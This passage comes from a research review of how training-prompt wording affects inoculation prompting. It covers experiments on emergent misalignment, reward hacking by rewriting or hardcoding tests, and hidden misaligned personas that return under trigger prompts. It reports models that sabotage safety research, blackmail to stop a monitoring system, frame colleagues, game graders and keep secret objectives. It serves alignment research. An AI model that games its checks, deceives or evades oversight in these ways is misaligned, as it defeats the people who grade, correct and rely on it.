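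Tan and colleagues infer that the effect doesn't depend on meaning here. They suggest that the model learns to give more weight to the word "owl", and that any prompt containing the word can account for this. They call the results preliminary. The result also wouldn't carry over to the insecure-code experiment, where the placebo shares most of its words with the specific prompt but doesn't work. So neither similar meaning nor shared vocabulary reliably predicts whether two training prompts will have the same effect.

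### Asking for honest behaviour or an honest character

All the experiments so far were meant to stop a bad trait from spreading, but Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, wanted a good trait to spread as far as possible. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the model answers a factual question, sometimes falsely, and then always replies honestly when the user asks whether the answer was true.

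They tested the fine-tuned model on long tasks where the system prompt gave it an objective and told it to keep that objective secret. In one task, the model had to plan a group's travel while booking only American Airlines flights, even though they were more expensive. After each task, they questioned the model and measured how many of three details about the secret objective it revealed. The original GPT-4.1 revealed none. The fine-tuned model, which had learned to admit small factual errors, revealed between 28% and 100%, depending on the task.

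Li and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with a system prompt in every example:

| System prompt in training | Effect on later confessions |
|---|---|
| *Honest behaviour*: "you always acknowledge and admit any mistakes or inaccuracies in your answers" when asked | Fell to zero in two of four tasks |
| *Honest persona*: "You are an assistant who values honesty above all else", with three more sentences in the same spirit | Rose in two of four tasks |
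| *Dishonest behaviour*: "You always insist that your initial response is correct", with more instructions never to back down | Rose in one of four tasks |

The honest-behaviour prompt also reduced confessions to zero in three of the four tasks when the model had an innocent cover story available. This fits the logic of inoculation: if the prompt already asks the model to admit factual mistakes, the training answers only show it following instructions, so training on them does little to make it more honest in general.

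The result for the honest persona is harder to explain, because in two tasks the prompt had the opposite of the expected effect. It asks for broad honesty, so it should have inoculated against broad honesty, just as "malicious" inoculates against broad malice. Like the honest-behaviour prompt, it includes a request to admit and correct mistakes. It also tells the model to be truthful when this "conflicts with your other objectives and values", which is close to the situation in the tests. That instruction may have helped the model connect its training with the later questioning, though no experiment checked this.

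The contrast is also weaker than it sounds in a one-line summary. The persona prompt increased confessions in only half of the tasks. Li and colleagues report a single seed for their fine-tuning, and their error bars for this comparison reflect variation in the test results, not between training runs. They conclude that developers would probably have to tune such prompts case by case.

In a related test, they trained the model only on the admissions, not on the preceding false answers. The model then revealed no details in any task. When they added "You must generate a false answer to the user's question." to the half of the examples with false answers, its honesty partly returned. The target text was the same in both cases, so one sentence of context changed how far the training generalized. But this test compares an instruction with no instruction, and the honest-behaviour and honest-persona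 prompts also differ in length, scope and content, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of wording.

### Insecure code for a class

The best-known example of framing changing what fine-tuning teaches comes from the original research on emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues used an educational comparison set in which user messages, in varied wording, requested insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as showing students what vulnerable code looks like. The answers were the same ones that had made other models broadly misaligned, but models trained on this set did not become broadly misaligned in the standard tests.

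But the added sentences change the request. A person reading the two sets of conversations would also draw different conclusions about the assistant's character, so this comparison doesn't show that models are sensitive to small rewordings.

Tan and colleagues interpret the educational framing as a form of inoculation. In support, they show that models trained with it still write insecure code about as often as models trained without it. They also gave these models the system prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" and asked the usual general questions. A small fraction of the answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4.1 gave none under the same prompt.

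Dubiński and colleagues repeated this check with more runs and a different cue. They wrapped each test question in text about preparing materials for a class. The text includes a statement that the answer "does not intentionally contain errors", so it isn't a request for anything harmful.

| Model and training data | Runs | Misaligned, standard questions | Misaligned, with teaching cue |
|---|---|---|---|
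| GPT-4.1, insecure code for a class | 7 | Near zero | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1, secure code | 7 | Near zero | Near zero |

The secure-code models show that the cue alone doesn't cause the misalignment. The educational framing prevented misalignment in ordinary conversations, but only partly in conversations that resemble the training data. The effect depends on the model, since the teaching cue produced only 0.3% misaligned answers with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

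### Which of these are paraphrases?

The cases below are ordered roughly by how close the two prompts are in meaning. When the two prompts in a pair have different numbers of runs, the table gives the smaller number.

| Pair | Same request? | Did the difference matter? | Model and runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Behave as if…" with and without "Special instruction:" | Yes | Little | Gemma 2B, 5 |
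| "Behave as if…" / "Respond as if…" | Yes, for most readers | Yes, a large loss | Gemma 2B, 5 |
| "You are malicious." / "You are evil." | Nearly | Yes, but the size is unclear | GPT-4.1, 3 |
| Two requests for code that passes only the given test | Nearly | Yes, best and worst of four | Qwen2-7B, 5 |
| Reviews with ambiance as a category / reviews "about ambiance" | Nearly, but one points to a tag | Yes, by less than 20 points | Llama 3 8B, 10 |
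| Long / short prompt about loving owls | Loosely | No, both worked | GPT-4.1, 3 |
| Describing the review pattern / telling the model to follow it | No | Yes, best and worst of six | Llama 3 8B, 10 |
| Code with a subtle error / placebo | No | Yes | GPT-4.1, 3 |
| Loving owls / loving birds | No | Yes | GPT-4.1, 3 |
| Loving owls / hating owls | No, the opposite | No, both worked | GPT-4.1, 3 |
| Honest behaviour / honest persona | No | Yes, in some tasks | GPT-4.1, one reported seed |
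| Insecure code with / without a class | No | Yes | GPT-4.1, 7 with the class |

The claim that small rewordings can change an alignment technique rests on four of these pairs: "behave" and "respond", "malicious" and "evil", the two requests for cheating code, and the two descriptions of the review data. The first pair is the most convincing. Only the verb changes, the loss is large, and there were at least five runs per wording, though the model has only two billion parameters. The "malicious" and "evil" result matters because the model is much larger and the trait more serious, but it needs repeating because there were only three runs per prompt. The coding and review pairs support the same conclusion with more runs, though the prompts in each pair differ slightly in meaning.

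In all four pairs, the researchers chose the contrast after seeing results from a larger set of prompts. The pairs therefore show that a few words can matter a great deal, but a developer can't use them to estimate how often this happens. The two paraphrases that made little difference show that it doesn't always happen.

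## Does the wording matter in reinforcement learning too?

Wording probably matters in reinforcement learning too, but there is less evidence than for supervised fine-tuning. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that changing what a training prompt asks for or permits can change what reinforcement learning teaches, but researchers have hardly tested close paraphrases.

### One prompt, two roles

When Shi and colleagues reworded an instruction, all their models still trained on the same target answers. Reinforcement learning makes such a clean comparison harder, because the model writes its own training data. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an update works like this:

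1. The model reads the training prompt *t* and a question *x*, and writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16.
2. A grader gives each answer yᵢ a reward Rᵢ, such as 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The algorithm compares each answer with its group by computing the advantage Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable, given *t* and *x*, and the others less so.

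Leaving out some technical corrections, the average update is

E_{y ∼ p(· | t, x)} [A(y) ∇ log p(y | t, x)],

where ∇ log p is the direction in which to move the weights to make the answer more probable. The training prompt appears twice. Under the E, it determines which answers the model samples. Inside the brackets, it is the condition under which training reinforces them. Rewording the prompt can therefore change both the data and what the model learns from them.

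The wording could have a large effect on the data. Suppose 1% of a model's answers exploit a flaw in the grader under one wording, and 10% do under another. With 16 answers per question, a group contains at least one exploit 15% of the time under the first wording and 81% of the time under the second, so the model has many more chances to learn the exploit under the second. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

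Inoculation prompting is more complicated in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the bad answers are already in the data, so asking for them changes only the condition under which the model learns to give them. In reinforcement learning, asking for them also makes the model produce more of them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the developer as accepting this in the hope of moving the triggers for harmful behaviour outside the usual range of prompts.

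A developer can also separate the two roles by sampling answers under one prompt and reinforcing them under another, which researchers call recontextualization. For example, the developer might sample answers under a prompt that discourages cheating and reinforce them under one that permits it. In the formula, *t* stays under the E and a different prompt *t′* goes inside the brackets. To find out which role makes a paraphrase matter, a developer could use the same method with two wordings and compare all four combinations of sampling and training prompt.

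### Templates in reasoning training

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* how much the context can affect the sampled answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, with three templates (the fixed text around each question). The scores below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks before any reinforcement learning.

| Template | Content | Starting score |
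|---|---|---|
| R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek | Describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks first and then answers, with tags around each part | 7.9% |
| Qwen-Math | Asks for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer in a set format | 24.2% |
| None | Only the question | 33.1% |

After reinforcement learning on suitable questions, all three reached about 40%, which closed most of the initial gap. But which questions were suitable depended on the template. With the R1 template, training on a narrow set of questions led to a lower score. With the Qwen-Math template, the best result came from training on 8,000 simple grade-school problems, even though the benchmarks were much harder.

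Liu and colleagues suggest that when a template fits a model badly, reinforcement learning has to supply most of the improvement and needs a broad set of questions. When the template fits, training mainly reinforces reasoning the model can already do. Comparing templates on a single question set could therefore be misleading. These templates differ in format and content as well as wording, so the experiment provides little evidence about paraphrases.

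*Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) used prompts that look more alike. The prompts shared one template but differed in the instruction and the matching tag, so that the model had to reason, plan, write code, recall relevant knowledge or use examples before answering. The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B with each prompt on about 30,000 mathematics problems.

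The rewards rose in much the same way during all five runs, but the resulting models differed:

| Instruction before answering | Average over five benchmarks | Coding benchmark | Average answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | 47.0% | 70.1% | 1,039 |
| Plan | 45.6% | 68.9% | 962 |
| Write code | 46.6% | 78.0% | 919 |
| Recall knowledge | 44.0% | 73.2% | 1,078 |
| Use examples | 47.6% | 72.6% | 774 |

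The untrained model averaged 40.6%, so every prompt helped. The differences in overall score are small and could easily be chance, with only one run per prompt. One of the benchmarks seems to have only 30 problems, since its scores move in steps of 3.3 points. The differences in style are more convincing, because most of the models showed the largest increase in the behaviour their prompt had asked for. The exception was the model told to use examples, which rarely used any and gave answers similar to those of the model told to reason.

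The choice of instruction seemed to matter more in a smaller model. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 24.5% after training with the "reason" prompt and 13.2% with the "plan" prompt, both below its initial 31.9%. Half the reward was for using the right format, and the model trained with the "plan" prompt learned to produce well-formatted answers without solving the problems, scoring zero on all three mathematics tests.

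These prompts differ by only a few words, but they differ in meaning, and the grader checked for a different tag each time. The two prompts in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) also differ in meaning. The long prompt keeps the short one's format requirement but adds reasoning strategies and a recommendation to use words such as "wait" and "alternatively".

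### Permission to cheat

Much of the alignment research on this question concerns *reward hacking*, earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading without doing the task as intended. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to hack coding tasks also became misaligned in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research. When the system prompt described hacking as acceptable during training, the models still hacked but did not become broadly misaligned.

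Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced this effect with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 programming problems and deliberately made the tests wrong, so that a correct program would fail. The system prompt described two ways around this: ending the program before any test runs, or hardcoding the expected outputs. In some conditions, they added one of two passages from the experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues:

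| Name | Key wording | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| "hack okay" | "your task is just to make the grading script pass" | Redefines the task and calls this an unusual request, without mentioning hacking |
| "please hack" | "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" | Asks for hacking, explains that it helps to test the environment, and calls it "helpful, aligned behavior in this case" |

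They trained five models per condition and tested them on scenarios unrelated to the coding problems. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, and in another it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. An automated auditor gave eight more scores. Models that learned to hack under the plain prompt became more misaligned, while those that learned to hack with the added permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

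This is good evidence that permission matters, although there wasn't much misalignment to prevent. Without the blackmail test, the overall score (from 0 to 1) was 0.265 for the original model and 0.298 for the models that hacked under the plain prompt. The result also doesn't always replicate. Jose and Stastny note that Satvik Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute saw no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested.

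Jose and Stastny mainly wanted to know whether they could teach the model the same idea before reinforcement learning, without changing the training prompt. They generated about 56,000 documents (roughly 200 million tokens) in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses. One imitates a magazine article from 2035 about how AI safety researchers came to value such exploits. They trained the model on these documents mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text, then ran the same reinforcement learning with the plain prompt.

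The documents seemed to work at first. The model spoke much more favourably about reward hacking, kept to this view in debates, and approved of its own hacked solutions. But after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than the models that hadn't been trained on the documents. Its four runs had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five ordinary runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. An exact test gives p = 0.008, the lowest value possible with so few runs.

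Some of this gap existed before reinforcement learning, because the documents alone made the model much more willing to use blackmail. Without the blackmail test, its score rose from 0.298 to 0.432, still about four times the increase in the ordinary model. The extra misalignment probably didn't come from more practice at hacking. The prepared model started hacking sooner, but learning stops once every answer in a group hacks successfully, because the advantages shrink to almost nothing.

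Documents can influence later training in other cases. Jose and Stastny wrote another 19,000 documents that linked reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine whether an act is right. A model trained on these gave more consequentialist answers after it learned to hack. Jose and Stastny suggest that their documents could create a new association but couldn't override the existing one between hacking and bad character. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, and a larger or better collection of documents might do more.

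Despite this contrast, the model appeared to accept the idea in both cases. These results suggest that checking whether two training prompts are equivalent by asking the model what it thinks of each could miss differences in what the model learns from them.

### Telling the model about the loophole

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simpler environment for studying reward hacking. The model gets a few numbers and must combine them to reach a target. It returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test that checks it. It can solve the puzzle or rewrite the test to accept any answer. The training reward depends on the test and on formatting, but the researchers can also check the arithmetic to see whether the model really solved the puzzle.

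They first fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which happened to involve cheating. The models rarely cheated after this step, but after reinforcement learning with the ordinary prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated more than 96% of the time.

Khalifa and colleagues then repeated the reinforcement learning with two extra sentences. In these, they told the models that the environment has a loophole, explained how to override the test, and promised that "the test will pass perfectly". With these sentences, both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated almost every time. When the researchers removed the sentences at test time, the cheating almost disappeared.

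This is an extreme case of conditionalization. It compares one trained model under two evaluation prompts, so it doesn't measure a wording effect. The comparison with ordinary training shows that adding the sentences changed what the model learned, but those sentences also changed the prompt's content. The technique also reduced the share of puzzles the model really solved early in training, and that share only partly recovered.

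Zhao and colleagues got a much weaker result with a similar prompt. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that accepts the model's own test function as long as it runs without error. An empty function therefore gets the same reward as a correct solution. In their inoculation prompt, they described this loophole and promised that a solution using it "will be marked as perfectly correct". The table gives the percentage of answers in which the model hacked the grader, with standard deviations.

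| Evaluation prompt | Trained under a plain programmer prompt | Trained under the loophole prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The plain programmer prompt | 49.8 ± 7.8 | 42.7 ± 10.4 |
| No system prompt | 41.8 ± 6.2 | 23.3 ± 17.4 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 54.7 ± 7.2 | 45.1 ± 11.5 |
| "Do not resort to reward hacking." | 53.6 ± 8.7 | 39.1 ± 14.8 |

The original model never hacked under any of these prompts. After ordinary training, telling the model not to hack made no apparent difference. Inoculation lowered the hacking rate in every row, but the same models produced all four rows, and their results varied a lot. If the figures come from three seeds, like those in a related plot by Zhao and colleagues, even the largest drop is less than two standard errors. Zhao and colleagues also tried persona-preserving regularization, which cut hacking to at most 0.2%.

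The two loophole prompts mean much the same thing, but one nearly eliminated hacking at test time and the other reduced it only somewhat. We can't attribute this difference to the wording, because the models, tasks and earlier fine-tuning also differed. A developer who used either prompt in a new setting would have little basis for predicting the result.

### OpenAI's goblins

A less serious case shows how a habit can spread beyond the prompt it started with. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. After GPT-5.4, the company noticed an even larger increase and traced it to "Nerdy", a personality users could select. Its system prompt began "You are an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human" and called for playful language. The parts OpenAI published don't mention goblins or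 any other creature.

ChatGPT's Nerdy style accounted for 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. The prompt was only part of the reason. OpenAI compared answers to the same problems during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

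OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as creature words became more common with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. The absolute increase without the prompt can still be small. For example, if a word doubles from 10% to 20% of answers with the prompt, it might double from only 0.1% to 0.2% without it.

The company also describes how the habit could grow. Some of the model's answers that mention goblins end up in the data for later supervised fine-tuning, which makes the next model more likely to use the word. OpenAI found many such examples in the training data for GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. By then OpenAI had retired the personality, removed the reward and started filtering creature words from its data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training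 before the company found the cause.

In a small supervised experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a model to mention goblins under the first sentence of the Nerdy prompt. The habit mostly stayed with that prompt, appearing 62 percentage points more often there than under others. So the prompt alone may not explain why the habit spread at OpenAI. It plausibly spread because answers were reused across several stages of training, though OpenAI's evidence comes from tracing what happened, not from a controlled experiment. OpenAI also doesn't report training a model with a reworded Nerdy prompt, which might have produced fewer goblins for the reward to reinforce.

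### The nearest thing to a paraphrase test

Khalifa and colleagues come closest to comparing paraphrases in reinforcement learning. To stop the cheating in Countdown-Code, they tried two prompts that both forbid changes to the test:

| Version | Wording, in part | Puzzles really solved |
|---|---|---|
| Milder | "Do not modify the test.py file or change the verify_solution function." | Settled near 40% |
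| Stricter | "You MUST NOT modify test.py, override verify_solution, or use any tricks" | Fell to zero |

Both prompts tell the model to solve the puzzle legitimately, and both kept cheating below 20%. But the model trained with the stricter prompt, which a developer might reasonably choose to be safe, solved no puzzles. When Khalifa and colleagues instead removed the cheating examples before the first round of fine-tuning, the model solved about 78% of puzzles.

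Two problems make it hard to treat this as a large wording effect. The stricter prompt adds a warning that any attempt to cheat will invalidate the solution, and its ban on "any tricks" is broader, so the two prompts don't make quite the same request. Khalifa and colleagues also don't mention repeating the runs with other seeds, and a single collapse could be due to chance.

Jose and Stastny ran each condition several times, but their two permission prompts make clearly different requests. Both prompts prevented broad misalignment in the ordinary model. In the model trained on documents, "hack okay" worked unreliably, even though it fits what the documents say about hacking. This suggests that a model's earlier training can affect which prompt works better.

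None of these studies compares close paraphrases over several seeds. Such a test would take many runs because reinforcement learning results vary so much between runs. If the standard deviation were 10 points, roughly what Zhao and colleagues found for hacking rates, researchers would need about 16 runs per wording for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference.

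## Is it the wording, or the mismatch between training and test prompts?

Many results on inoculation prompting could be due to the mismatch between training and test prompts rather than the wording of the inoculation prompt. In a typical experiment, the ordinary model is trained and tested without a system prompt. The inoculated model is trained with a prompt such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant." and given the same tests without it. The two models therefore differ in whether their training and test prompts match, as well as in the content of their training prompts. Perhaps the inoculated model would have learned to associate the bad behaviour with any fixed sentence, and the behaviour disappeared at test time only because the sentence was missing.

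Training a third model under an irrelevant sentence helps to separate these possibilities. Let *n* be the neutral test prompt, *t* the inoculation prompt and *u* the irrelevant sentence. Since B(s; t) is the rate of a trait when a model trained under t is tested under s,

B(n; n) − B(n; t) = [B(n; n) − B(n; u)] + [B(n; u) − B(n; t)].

The left side is the total reduction from inoculation. The first bracket is the part that comes from training with an irrelevant sentence and leaving it out at test time, and the second is what the content of the inoculation prompt adds.

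### Seven experiments rebuilt

Riché and Warncke ran this control in seven setups based on the experiments by Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues. They used instruction-tuned models weaker than GPT-4.1 and compared four kinds of training prompt:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Inoculating | "Give a playful response to the following message:" |
| Rephrased | Usually thousands of rewordings of the inoculating prompt, spread over the training examples |
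| Irrelevant | "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." |
| Neutral | "You are a helpful assistant." |

Before training, they checked that the irrelevant prompts didn't elicit the traits.

The first setup used about 10,000 answers that each showed two traits, such as being in French and being playful. The goal was to teach the model French but not playfulness. A single fixed inoculation prompt suppressed both. Using thousands of rephrasings instead brought back most of the French and only a little of the playfulness. But irrelevant prompts also suppressed some traits partly or completely, and this suppression grew with the size of the training set.

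The table shows how strongly Riché and Warncke rated the evidence for each effect across the setups.

| Setup | Irrelevant prompts suppress a trait | A fixed inoculation prompt weakens both traits | Rephrasing brings back the wanted trait, and sometimes the unwanted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of traits, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capital letters | No, the opposite | Strong | Strong |
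| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Answers that game a stated grading rule | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Code that cheats on tests | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Persuasive but toxic Reddit replies | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |

The Spanish setup shows most clearly that a mismatch between training and test prompts doesn't always suppress what a model has learned. When Riché and Warncke tested on general chat questions, the models trained under irrelevant prompts showed the traits more than the ordinary model did. On maths questions like those in the training data, irrelevant prompts made no difference, because both traits were already near their maximum.

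In the setups with medical advice, insecure code and gamed grading, the wanted trait was the narrow behaviour in the data, and the unwanted one was emergent misalignment. Even replacing one neutral prompt with another, which few researchers would consider an intervention, reduced misalignment. Models trained under the default Qwen system prompt and tested under "You are a helpful assistant." were less misaligned than models trained and tested under the second prompt.

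One irrelevant prompt, which gave the model the persona of a chess player, reduced misalignment without reducing the bad medical advice. This may be because the training data demonstrate the advice directly, while misalignment is a side effect that a change of context can disrupt more easily. But Riché and Warncke measured the advice on the training examples themselves, where a weaker tendency to give bad advice would be harder to notice.

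Rephrasing usually weakened the protection against unwanted traits. In the medical setup, it brought back most of the bad advice but left only a slight reduction in misalignment. With insecure code, it removed the protection. Riché and Warncke also added a separate wanted trait, citing sources, to the medical and Reddit data. With this data, a fixed inoculation prompt made the model cite sources more, and rephrasing brought back only part of the unwanted trait. They suggest that misalignment and toxicity may make a model less likely to cite sources.

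When rephrasing restores a trait, the fixed wording may have been suppressing it. But thousands of different prompts may also make it harder for the model to learn the link between the request and the unwanted trait, which would weaken inoculation itself. Riché and Warncke acknowledge that they can't separate these effects. Rephrasing also leaves some fixed cues in place, because the special tokens around a system message stay the same when its text changes.

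They ran one seed per result, many of the trait pairs were correlated, and they couldn't reproduce some of the original baselines. So the evidence is better for the general pattern than for any single comparison. They conclude that conditionalization explains part of the effect of inoculation prompting in at least some setups, but they can't say how much. They don't think it explains everything, because they believe that when the technique works well, it mainly affects the unwanted trait.

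### Prompts that leave nothing to learn

Riché and Warncke also describe a problem they call the optimal policy confound. Suppose the training prompt asks for harmful medical advice and the training answers contain it. A model that follows the prompt already predicts those answers well, so it may look well behaved at test time only because it has learned very little from training.

This differs from inoculation, which should block one trait while letting the model learn the rest. Riché and Warncke tried two inoculation prompts in the insecure-code setup. The one that described general misalignment didn't work, but the one that asked for insecure code did. The second prompt might therefore have worked because the model learned little overall.

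A simple check is whether the model still learned the wanted trait, as Tan and colleagues tested with GPT-4.1. Their models trained under "You are a malicious, evil assistant." still wrote highly insecure code without that prompt, so training had taught them something. The confound also doesn't fit the coding experiment by Wichers and colleagues, although Riché and Warncke suspect one of its prompts. Before training, the base model never followed the request to cheat, so the prompt can't have made the training answers easy to predict.

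### Sentences about C#, Alice and mosquitoes

Wichers and colleagues had already considered the mismatch explanation. In their coding experiment, they trained models under four instructions unrelated to cheating, such as "Do not write any code in C#." These worked much worse than the instructions that asked for cheating. "Answer in English." also did poorly as an inoculation prompt against sycophancy, and so did prompts about the wrong topic in the restaurant-review experiment. The evaluators removed both the relevant and the irrelevant prompts at test time, so the mismatch alone can't explain why the relevant ones did better.

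Mismatch could still account for part of the benefit. In a summary of the work, Anthropic describes the effect of irrelevant changes as "much smaller", which doesn't rule out some effect.

In 2024, Kaifeng Lyu and colleagues proposed using a mismatch deliberately as a safety method. Their method, "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing", trains a model with neutral prompts and adds a safety instruction at test time. Wichers and colleagues used it as a baseline, and inoculation consistently did better. That comparison is only indirect evidence about mismatch, because the safety instruction also tells the model how to behave.

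Tan and colleagues tested the role of content more directly by first teaching the model to associate names with languages. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in German under the system prompt "You are Alice." and in Spanish under "You are Bob." Then they trained it on more German answers under "You are Alice.", and it still answered in Spanish as Bob. When they put the additional German answers under "You are a helpful assistant." instead, German spread to Bob's answers as well.

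They also skipped the first stage and trained a fresh model on German answers under "You are Alice." The sentence was the same as before and was again absent from the test, but this model answered in German as Bob too. This suggests that the sentence had limited the spread of German because of what the first model had learned about Alice. The comparison is imperfect because the first stage had also taught that model to speak Spanish as Bob, but the helpful-assistant result shows that this training alone wasn't enough to prevent German answers.

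*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also tested this kind of prompt on three models with 6.9 billion parameters. Prompts that elicit the unwanted trait reduced emergent misalignment more than placebo prompts did, and the strongest of them cut it from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%. Some of this protection remained when the training prompt was also present at test time, which suggests that the benefit did not come only from the mismatch created by removing the prompt.

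An experiment described on a web forum provides data on both explanations. The experimenter fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical advice under different system prompts, then asked the resulting models 41 non-medical questions with no added system prompt.

| Training system prompt | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 37.4% |
| Three neutral facts, including "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all." | 14.3% |
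| 2,500 rewordings of the malicious prompt | 16.7% |
| "You are a malicious, evil assistant." | 3.6% |
| No fine-tuning | 3.7% |

The fixed malicious prompt lowered the rate by 33.8 points, and the neutral facts alone lowered it by 23.1. By this calculation, mismatch accounts for about two thirds of the effect, and content accounts for the remaining 10.7 points.

But the order of the comparison matters. The rewordings kept the content but removed the fixed sentence, and they lowered the rate by 20.7 points. Keeping the wording fixed then adds only 13.1 points, so the content accounts for about three fifths of the effect. Both a fixed sentence and relevant content seem to help, but their contributions overlap, so giving either one an exact share would be misleading.

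The choice of test questions also matters. On a set of eight questions, the models trained under neutral facts and under the malicious prompt gave misaligned answers 0.4% and 0.0% of the time, respectively. A researcher who used only those questions would have concluded that a sentence about mosquitoes works as well as the malicious prompt. Each condition had one model, so some of these differences may also be due to chance.

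These results are hard to reconcile with the GPT-4.1 experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which neither a placebo prompt nor a meaningless string protected against emergent misalignment. The model, training data and tests all differ, but none of these differences clearly explains the disagreement. Researchers therefore can't assume that an irrelevant prompt will be harmless in a new setting, or that it will prevent emergent misalignment there.

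### Traits that come back

If training has tied a trait to its context, the trait should return when some of that context returns. Tan and colleagues found this in their inoculated insecure-code models, which seemed aligned with no system prompt but became misaligned again when given "You are evil." The models might simply have been obeying that prompt. More surprisingly, "You write secure code." also brought back some of the misalignment, even though the training data contained insecure code.

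Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculated GPT-4.1 models under a wider range of prompts. Misalignment returned under harmless ones such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." It was especially common under a prompt that told the model not to worry about offending people. Rates across their test prompts reached 31%. The harmless prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on models trained on secure code, so they must have brought out something the insecure code had taught.

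The effect was even stronger in models trained on Hitler's biography under "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With that prompt back in place, they called themselves Hitler nearly 100% of the time, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. In this case, inoculation made the behaviour rarer by default but more likely when the training prompt was present.

The triggers were also hard to guess. "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought the persona back in up to 90% of replies from some models and in none from others, though the models differed only in their seeds. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could bring it back. A model trained under a different inoculation prompt, about a well-known person of the 20th century, called itself Hitler again only under prompts very close to the original. So the content of the training prompt may affect how many other prompts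 can trigger the trait. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* finds that similarity in wording only partly predicts which prompts trigger it.

Dubiński and colleagues also describe a small experiment by Joseph Bejjani with a model trained on risky financial advice. The inoculation prompts that best prevented misalignment also triggered it most strongly when he put them back at test time. We would expect this if a good inoculation prompt works partly by teaching the model to associate misalignment with that prompt.

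The forum experiment shows why such tests need an untrained model for comparison:

| Test prompt | Model trained under that prompt or kind of prompt | Original model |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a malicious, evil assistant." | 36.8% | 39.7% |
| A neutral fact from training | 22.6% | 0.2% |
| "Iceland has many mosquitoes everywhere." | 22.9% | 0.0% |
| "The Sahara desert was once entirely green." | 23.8% | 0% |
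| "Respond using complete sentences only." | 0.3% | 0% |

Restoring the malicious prompt produced many misaligned answers, but the original model gave just as many under the same prompt, so that result isn't evidence of hidden misalignment. This objection doesn't apply to the model trained under neutral facts, because those facts have almost no effect on the original model.

This model also gave misaligned answers when the system prompt stated a fact it had not seen in training. Four new facts as long as the training facts produced such answers 17% to 24% of the time, and one about continental drift, three times as long, produced them 24.5% of the time. The one instruction tested had no such effect. The model may have learned to misbehave whenever the system prompt states a fact, although a single instruction is weak evidence for that rule. Training under three facts instead of one may have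 encouraged it to generalize this way.

If the rule is right, a meaningless training prompt could be a poor safety measure. Developers often put facts in system prompts, such as the date or a description of their product, and any of these might trigger the behaviour. The model trained under the malicious prompt showed almost none of the behaviour under the new facts for which the experimenter reports its results. But Dubiński and colleagues saw harmless prompts trigger the behaviour in GPT-4.1 models trained with the same inoculation, so a relevant prompt isn't a reliable fix either.

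Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, describe similar problems when every training example has the same inoculation prompt. Prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait can still bring it out, and the wanted trait weakens under ordinary prompts.

### Cues that nobody added

A model can tie a trait to its context without a special training prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the usual questions twice, first with no system prompt and then with one that told the model to put its answer in a Python string.

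| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without the format instruction, misalignment stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and below 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in all mixtures up to 90% insecure code, apparently because the code itself had become the cue for misalignment.

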